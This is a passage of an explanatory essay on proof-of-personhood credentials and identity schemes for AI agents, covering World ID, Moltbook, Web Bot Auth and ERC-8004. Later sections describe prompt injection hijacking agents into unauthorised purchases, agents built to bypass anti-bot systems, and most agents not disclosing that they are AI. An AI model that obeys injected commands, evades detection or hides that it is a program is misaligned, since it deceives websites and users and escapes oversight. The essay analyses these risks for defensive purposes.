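The spam network in the earlier example of X's fee earned 50 cents a month from each account. If each person can verify only one account, the network loses money when a credential rents for more than 50 cents a month. If each person can verify five, it makes a profit until the rent reaches $2.50. At one account per person, a rent of $8 costs the network as much as X's subscription did. But honest users pay nothing for their own credentials, whereas X charged them the same as the spammers.

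The rent for a credential depends on what the lender gives up. A keen user of a site would lose their own account there, and could not get another if the site banned the credential. Someone who never visits the site gives up almost nothing, and because the codes for different sites are unconnected, a ban at one site does not affect the credential's use at others. The privacy that protects honest holders also prevents the issuer from noticing when one credential has opened accounts at forty sites in an hour.

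The operator does face some difficulties that a subscription fee would not create. It has to recruit 10,000 people, equivalent to one in every 600 of World's sign-ups by July 2024, and any of them might expose the scheme. When a site bans an account, the operator needs another person. Adler and colleagues also argue that a limited supply would push up the price of bought credentials. They compare the danger with the existing trade in fraudulent social media accounts, and cite an estimate that the underground market for registering accounts was worth between $4.8 million and $128.1 million a year as of 2022. That range is too wide to show much about prices, but it confirms that such accounts have buyers.

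World's payments may have made matters worse, because people who had their irises scanned for tokens might plausibly accept a second offer for the ID itself. World's defence is Face Auth, which compares a new selfie with the Orb photograph, so a buyer can't pass the check without the seller. But the seller can still take selfies on request. If a site asked for a two-minute check once a month, 10,000 accounts would need about 333 hours of work a month. At $3 an hour, that is $1,000, or ten cents an account. Regular checks would therefore end one-off sales but add little to the cost of an organised rental business.

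Facebook Verified does worse on this test because Meta has not published a limit on accounts per face. One willing person could put their photos on many profiles and verify each one. Meta may have an unpublished limit, or may detect these groups of profiles in other ways.

Like X's fee, these limits do little to stop a lone impostor, who needs only one account and can honestly prove they are human for free. The credential helps only after the site catches the impostor, by making it harder for them to return. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that a personhood credential does not confirm who its holder is, and they present it as a remedy for large-scale deception.

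### Coercion and exclusion

A sales document for the Zoom badge proposes that World set up an Orb at the client's office so that "any employee can verify their World ID". Regulators in Kenya and the Philippines thought a payment in tokens was enough to undermine consent, and a request from an employer is harder to refuse than a payment. An employer could reduce the pressure by accepting another form of proof, such as a call back to a known number.

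Adler and colleagues warn that a hostile government could also stop dissidents from getting credentials, for instance by keeping the necessary hardware out of the country, and then dismiss their posts as the work of bots. An abusive partner could force someone to hand over their private key. The codes depend only on the key and the name of the site, so anyone who has the key can recompute them and, with access to a site's records, find the victim's account. Supporters can fairly reply that credentials are safer than real-name systems because the issuer never learns where people use them. That protects people from websites that try to identify them and from leaked databases, but much less from someone who can take their phone.

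Each scheme also leaves people out. About 850 million people have no official identity document, according to a World Bank figure that Adler and colleagues cite, so credentials based on documents would miss them. Iris scans require an Orb, and not everyone lives near one. Facebook Verified is open only where Meta has launched it. PPC Land's *Meta's free Facebook badge blocks Pages, ProMode and under-18 accounts* (2026) notes that it is also closed to ProMode accounts, which leaves out many creators. The check needs photos of the user's face on the profile, so it does not suit people who keep their face off Facebook for safety.

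Exclusion does more harm when a credential controls access to a public service than when it unlocks free Tinder Boosts. Adler and colleagues recommend that platforms use credentials for extra features, and that issuers provide fallback procedures for people whose circumstances change. They also argue that doing nothing would exclude people, because websites that can't recognise bots may come to distrust every stranger. Their example is a man who lost his fluent speech after an illness and now uses an AI copy of his voice. Companies that screen callers for synthetic voices keep rejecting him, and a personhood credential would let him show that he is a real person.

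### A human who posts AI text

His case also shows why proof of personhood cannot establish who or what wrote a message. A verified human can have AI write every post, or hand the account to a program after signing up. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that a catfisher (someone who courts victims under an invented persona) could give a verified dating profile to an AI. They suggest that sites look for signs of automation, such as an account that is active at all hours, but an operator could avoid that sign by running the program only during normal waking hours.

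They reply that limits on accounts still reduce the damage. A catfisher with one profile finds fewer victims than one with hundreds, and someone spreading falsehoods from a single account cannot fake a crowd that agrees. This is a good reason to count people in polls, petitions and product reviews. It is less reassuring to someone reading private messages on Facebook Marketplace, where Meta presents its badge as a sign that there is "a real person on the other end", because the selfie shows, at best, that there was one on the day of the check.

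Zoom's badge is stronger here because it compares the live picture with the enrolled face. But a participant who reads out an AI's answers would still correctly pass the check, since their face matches. Employers worried about this in job interviews would need a different test.

### Dependence on one issuer

A site that accepts only one issuer's credentials gives that issuer power over its users. Adler and colleagues note that an issuer may choose which services to support, as credit card networks have done with pornography. World's upgrade introduced fees for apps that use World ID (Mahasenan, 2026, *World ID Expands With Tinder, Zoom Features*). Charging apps is better than charging users, but an app that has built its sign-up process around World would find it hard to refuse a higher price.

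The issuer may also run into financial or legal trouble. World's token has lost about 95% of its peak value, and Tools for Humanity told its staff about layoffs in June 2026. If a sole issuer closed, or a regulator ordered it to delete its data, nobody could enrol or recover a lost credential, and sites would have to find a replacement quickly.

A dishonest issuer would be harder to notice than a failing one. It could add 10,000 public keys for people who do not exist, and every website would accept them because the list contains no names. Adler and colleagues recommend independent audits and open-source software. They also suggest governance by a group of governments and organisations, similar to the body that coordinates internet domain names.

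They consider competition between issuers the better safeguard, since users who distrust iris scans could choose a credential based on a passport, and a site could drop an issuer that misbehaved. But each additional issuer weakens the limit on accounts. If a site accepts three issuers that don't compare their records, one person can open three accounts. An operator who pays each person $8 a month for all three credentials needs only 3,334 people to run 10,000 fake accounts, and the monthly cost falls from $80,000 to about $27,000. Issuers that rely on the same identity card could check privately whether someone has already used it with another issuer, but this wouldn't work between an issuer that checks passports and one that scans irises.

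## Certificates for AI agents, 2024 to 2026

An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that carries out tasks for someone, such as booking a flight, with little supervision. An agent credential is a digital record that ties an agent to an operator, a user or a set of permissions. World ID and Facebook Verified are meant to show that an account belongs to a human, while agent credentials are for accounts and website visitors that are openly programs.

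### From bot labels to Moltbook

Twitter began testing a label for automated accounts in September 2021 and offered it to all of them in February 2022. The label showed that a program ran the account and named the human-run account responsible for it. The label was optional, and although the owner of an account that posted earthquake alerts had good reason to use it, a spammer did not, so an account without a label could be run by a person or a program.

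Moltbook, a discussion site modelled on Reddit, opened in late January 2026 to AI agents only and invited humans to watch. Each new agent received a link to pass to its owner and an API key, a secret string that works as a password for programs. According to a copy of the sign-up instructions on ClawHub, a site that distributes add-ons for agents, the owner then confirmed an email address and posted a verification tweet. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) describes linking an agent to an owner as optional.

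Within days, the security company Wiz found that anyone could read and edit Moltbook's database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the site claimed 1.5 million agents but had only about 17,000 human owners, or 88 agents for each. Nothing stopped one person from registering millions. The database also exposed every agent's API key, so an outsider could post as any of them. Moltbook secured the database within hours, but it had no way to check that an "agent" was an AI, so a person could post as one with a single command.

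Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to measure how much of the activity on Moltbook came from agents acting on their own. The software behind most of the agents wakes them on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post at regular intervals. For 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. An account that posts exactly every four hours scores 0, and one with erratic timing scores above 1. By this measure, 15.3% of the accounts looked autonomous (below 0.5) and 54.8% looked human-influenced (above 1).

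Timing is an indirect measure, since a person can schedule posts and a program can post erratically. Li checked it mainly against a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect every agent by hand. Accounts with irregular timing made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours afterward, compared with 36.9% overall. But the first agents back would have had attentive owners, whoever wrote the posts. Li's finding about spam, that four accounts wrote 32% of all the comments, depends less on interpretation.

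Moltbook also introduced a challenge meant to let AIs in and keep humans out, but it made errors in both directions. *Autoreflection* (2026) examines an account called eudaemon_0 that posted 6,224 comments in eleven days, about one every two and a half minutes. That speed strongly suggests a program, yet the account failed the challenge, and Moltbook briefly suspended it before reinstating it as verified. *When Agents Talk* (2026) reports that people got past agent verification to run large spam campaigns. It also notes that owners write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, so even a genuine agent may be posting what its owner wants.

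Meta agreed to buy Moltbook on 10 March 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026). Vishal Shah of Meta, quoted by The Decoder, praised the site for establishing "a registry where agents are verified and tethered to human owners". The homepage claimed more than 2.8 million registered agents, but *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) counted 175,036 active ones in 61 days of data, or about one in sixteen.

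### Five things a credential could certify

Moltbook tried to establish that an account was an AI and who owned it, but most websites would need other information. Suppose Ana asks an agent to book her a flight for under $400, and the agent visits an airline's site.

| What the airline might want to know | Evidence that would support it | What the airline still would not know |
|---|---|---|
| Which company runs the agent | A signature made with the company's key | Whether the agent behaves well |
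| Whom it acts for | Authority signed by Ana | Whether it has understood her |
| What it may do | A $400 limit that the airline or card company enforces | Whether Ana would want this flight |
| Which model it uses | Usually just the company's word | What instructions the model has received |
| Whether it passed a safety test | A tester's signed report | Whether the tested version is the one running now |

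An airline can verify where a message came from without knowing how the sender will behave. If a company's agent books the wrong flight a thousand times, every signature is still valid. Company certificates in browsers had the same limit, because they identified a legal entity but didn't show whether it was honest.

Knowing who operates an agent is still useful when something goes wrong, because a customer who deals with an agent of unknown origin has nobody to hold responsible. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) discusses a case in which Air Canada denied liability for what its online chatbot had told a customer. The judge held the airline responsible because the chatbot was part of its own service.

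### An ID for each conversation

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an ID to each running instance of an AI system, roughly one chat session. The paper compares this ID to an aircraft's tail number, which leads investigators to that aircraft's maintenance history as well as to facts about its model. Two sessions with the same AI model can behave very differently if their users give different instructions or an attacker hijacks one of them.

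Each ID would contain an identifier and attributes such as the system's documentation, a record of past incidents, and the IDs of any agents that created this one or that it created. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to run a phone scam, and the agent starts several others to make the calls. The telephone company records each caller's ID. When victims complain, investigators follow the links from the callers to the first agent and then, through the company that runs it, to the user.

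Chan and colleagues consider three attacks: altering an ID in transit, forging one in another author's name, and attaching a genuine ID to a different agent. Encryption, digital signatures and a cryptographic link between the ID and the agent's output can counter these. The proposal doesn't establish whether the author of an ID is trustworthy or whether the ID's contents are accurate. As Chan and colleagues note, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 by April 2024 without updating the original safety document, so an ID that linked to that document would have been genuine but out of date.

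### Authority from a user

An AI agent's ID does not show that a particular person asked it to book a flight. South and colleagues propose adding that proof by extending OpenID Connect, the technology that lets people sign in to one site with an account from another.

1. Ana logs in to an identity provider, such as Google.
2. She registers her agent with the provider. The company that makes the agent could do this for her automatically.
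3. She signs a delegation token, a small file that refers to her and the agent, sets out what the agent may do, and gives an expiry date or a way to cancel it.
4. The agent presents the token to the airline, which checks with the provider that it is valid.

If Ana only tells the agent not to spend more than $400, it may still overspend, because a language model can misread an instruction or be manipulated by prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in a web page or email that the agent reads. If the token contains the limit and the airline enforces it, the agent cannot buy a $4,000 ticket even if it is tricked into choosing one.

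People rarely write permissions in a form that software can enforce, so South and colleagues suggest that a language model translate an ordinary request into precise rules for the user to approve. They acknowledge that the translation may be wrong and that people who see too many approval requests start accepting them unread. They did not measure how often the translation fails, leaving that to later work.

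### One signed request

Neither scheme helps a website that has no arrangement with the agent's operator. Programs have long identified themselves to websites with a line of text called a User-Agent, which anyone can copy. In 2025 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, set up a group called Web Bot Auth to replace such methods. The IETF's announcement lists protecting websites and bots from impersonation as one of the group's aims.

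The group's current draft, by Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, relies on public-key signatures. An operator signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If Ana's agent runs at a company with the address agents.example and wants a page from airline.example, the exchange goes like this:

1. The company publishes its public key in a file at a fixed address on agents.example.
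2. The agent's software signs a short list of facts about the request. The list must include either the airline's domain name or the full address of the page. The signature also has a limited lifetime.
3. The software sends the request with the signature, a code showing which key it used, and the address of the key file.
4. The airline's server fetches the key file, unless it already has a copy, and checks the signature. A company that filters traffic for the airline can do this instead.
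5. If the signature is valid, the airline decides whether to admit, slow down or block requests from that address.

The airline learns that the holder of a key published at agents.example signed the request. As Meunier and Major point out, a valid signature does not reveal who is behind the agent, and it is not evidence that the agent is harmless or has permission for what it asks. The airline also learns nothing about Ana, because the draft does not cover users or delegation.

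This resembles a Bluesky domain handle, except that software reads the address instead of a person. People often miss a look-alike address, but a program that compares two addresses will detect a numeral in place of a letter. Somebody still has to decide which addresses to admit, and could put the wrong one on the list.

Someone who intercepted a signature covering only the airline's name could also attach it to a different request to the same airline until it expired, unless the airline rejected repeated signatures. Signing the page's full address and giving the signature a short lifetime both reduce this risk.

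Guerreiro (2026) and co-authors have drafted an addition, a "Signature Agent Card" on which an operator describes itself. The first version, on the IETF site, covers the agent's identity, purpose, expected request rate and keys. A card that gives an agent's purpose as customer support would show only that its operator wrote those words.

### Payment networks and public registries

Card companies have a stronger reason than most websites to check an agent's authority, because someone must bear the loss when an agent buys the wrong thing. Under Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, Mastercard registers and verifies agents before they can pay. Visa followed in October with its Trusted Agent Protocol, which uses signed requests to help shops tell approved shopping agents from other bots. Both companies already decide which banks and shops may use their networks, so they can expel an operator whose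 agents cause trouble.

ERC-8004, a standard for registering agents on blockchains, has no such gatekeeper. A blockchain is a public record that many computers maintain together, so no single company controls it. The standard went live on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026 and defines three registries. One gives each agent an identity that links to a file describing its services, another collects feedback from clients, and the third is for independent checks of an agent's work.

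Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, examined all 173,473 registrations on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

| Blockchain | Registered agents | Valid file and at least one declared service | Reviewers flagged as coordinated fakes | Rated agents with no valid feedback once flagged reviews are removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 32,343 | 3% | 73.5% | 15.8% |
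| BNB Smart Chain | 90,145 | 4% | 59.2% | 77.9% |
| Base | 50,985 | 15% | 90.6% | 86.8% |

Only about 7% of the registered agents had a valid file and declared a service. On Ethereum, owners registered almost half of the agents in batches, up to 182 at a time. The shares of fake reviewers are estimates that depend on the researchers' detection method, but the system's rules make faking easy. A reviewer needs no deposit and no record of having used the agent. The registry stops owners from rating their own agents, but they can do so from another account.

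The feedback registry also accepts scores of almost any size. The agent with the most reviews had 1,552, averaging 99.9, and a single additional review with a score of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero. Xiong and colleagues put the median cost of manipulating a reputation at between 0.3 and 5.5 US cents, depending on the blockchain. Some reviewers entered an agent's revenue as its score while others gave marks out of 100, so averages could be meaningless even without fraud.

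Defenders can reply that the standard's designers never offered the raw average as a measure of trust. The designers warned users to choose whose reviews to count and expected outside services to rate the reviewers, but those services did not yet exist. The registry for independent checks, the closest of the three registries to a safety test, had not gone live by the end of the study. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) defends a narrower purpose, making particular claims checkable. For instance, anyone can look up whether an agent received a payment it claims.

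### How many agents identify themselves

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) describes how 30 widely used agents behave. For 21 of them, it found no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI. Six present themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests.

That count is for 2025 and may have risen since. On 28 August 2025, Cloudflare, which filters traffic for a large share of the world's websites, announced its own system for recognising signed agents, in a post that *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) cites. Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google, so two of the companies best placed to spread the standard are helping to write it. But if one agent in 30 signs, a website can infer almost nothing from a missing signature.

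### Stolen keys and hijacked agents

Anyone who copies an agent's key can act as that agent, as Moltbook's exposed database showed on a large scale. Under Web Bot Auth, an operator that discovers a theft publishes a new key and removes the old one from its file. The address stays the same, so websites still recognise the operator. But a website that refreshes its copy of the file once a day, for example, might accept the stolen key for up to a day after the operator removes it. If a company signs for all its agents with one key, the thief could pose as any of them.

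Delegation tokens limit the damage better because each covers one task for one user and can expire within an hour. Chan and colleagues add that investigators should not treat an ID as conclusive evidence, since an innocent user may be unable to show that someone else misused it.

Prompt injection lets an attacker control an agent without stealing its key. The agent follows the attacker's commands, and its software signs the resulting requests with the genuine key, so the requests look normal to the website. Twitter's users similarly saw a genuine badge above the bitcoin posts of July 2020. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party could examine an agent's conversation for injected commands and add a certificate to its ID. They note that the examiner would see the whole conversation, which might include the user's private affairs.

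### Agents that change after approval

An operator can replace the model behind an approved agent without changing the agent's address or key. New instructions can change an agent just as much, even if the model stays the same.

Under ERC-8004, each agent's identity is a token that its owner can transfer. The agent's number stays the same after a transfer, and feedback is recorded against that number, so a buyer also acquires the reviews. Scammers buy old social media accounts for much the same reason, to take over an established reputation.

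Suzuki (2026), in *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, built a prototype that can detect when an agent's neural network has been replaced. Suzuki computed the network's weights, the numbers inside it that shape its behaviour, from the agent's private key and had a blockchain check the connection at every step. In a 2.36-day test, the blockchain accepted every genuine step, and in a separate trial it rejected a substitute network.

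The prototype has only 416 weights, which come from the key instead of from training. A commercial language model has many billions of weights learned from data, so the method would not carry over directly. The method also cannot show that the approved network behaves well, or that nobody has changed its instructions.

For ordinary agents, Chan and colleagues suggest giving a retrained system a new identifier that links to the old one, and auditing the attributes regularly. A tester could also put an expiry date on its approval. Both remedies cost money and depend on operators reporting their changes, and a dishonest operator would not report them.

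### Fees and gatekeepers

A directory of approved agents could charge for a listing, as X charges for its checkmark. The fee would deter impostors even less than it does on X, because one agent can hold thousands of conversations at once. If a listing cost $100 a month, a scammer whose agent contacted 10,000 people a month would pay one cent per person, while a student running one harmless agent would pay the same $100. The directory would also lose income whenever it expelled a paying member.

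Even without fees, a few companies could decide which agents can use the web. If a website leaves the choice to its traffic filter, the filter's default settings matter more than the standard. South and colleagues warn that a large identity provider would see which services each user's agents visit. As a more private alternative, they suggest verifiable credentials, which are signed statements that users hold themselves. These need more work before they match the older system at scale.

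Meta may come to hold several of these roles at once. Yildirim (2026) quotes its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in *Zuckerberg Wants To Build A Giant Online Network Of AI Agents* on his plan for a network of billions of the company's Muse agents working together. If Meta also kept the registry, it would check its own agents and decide whether a competitor's agent could take part.

Supporters of Web Bot Auth can answer that it needs no central list. Anyone with a web address can publish a key, and any website can check it without prior arrangement. The draft also does not define a way for websites to share assessments of an agent, so it cannot become a common blacklist by itself. But a new operator must earn acceptance from each website separately, while website owners already know established operators such as OpenAI.

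People who run agents on their own computers have the most to lose if websites start requiring IDs for agents. Chan and colleagues propose an automatic service, modelled on Let's Encrypt, to issue IDs to them. Small operators could then get IDs easily, but so could scammers.

### Agents that do not enrol

An operator that wants to avoid notice will not sign its requests. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* notes that BrowserUse markets its agent as able to bypass anti-bot systems and browse "like a human". Meunier and Major accept that some operators will not sign. Their draft is for honest clients that want websites to recognise them, and it cannot stop an operator from abandoning an address with a bad record and starting again at another.

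Signatures still help a website that wants to admit some agents. An attacker can send requests under a well-known agent's name, and without signatures the site must admit both the attacker and the agent or block both. If the agent signs its requests, the site can reject any that use its name without a valid signature. Twitter's old badge helped in a similar way, since it let readers pick out the real account but did not remove the fakes.

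Some researchers try to identify agents that do not announce themselves. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) sent AI tools to decoy websites and recorded the technical traces, or fingerprints, that the tools left. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) presents a similar system for identifying which agent made a visit. Fingerprinting does not need the operator's cooperation, but an operator who learns which traces identify an agent can try to change them.

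Governments could make IDs compulsory for some activities, as Singapore did for sender names on text messages, so that a missing ID would be a warning. Chan and colleagues favour this for large financial transactions and for services through which agents contact people, such as telephone networks. For other activities, they advise websites to keep admitting agents without IDs, perhaps with a limit on each agent's requests. That limit would slow an agent that floods a forum with posts but would hardly affect one that sends a single convincing message to the right person.
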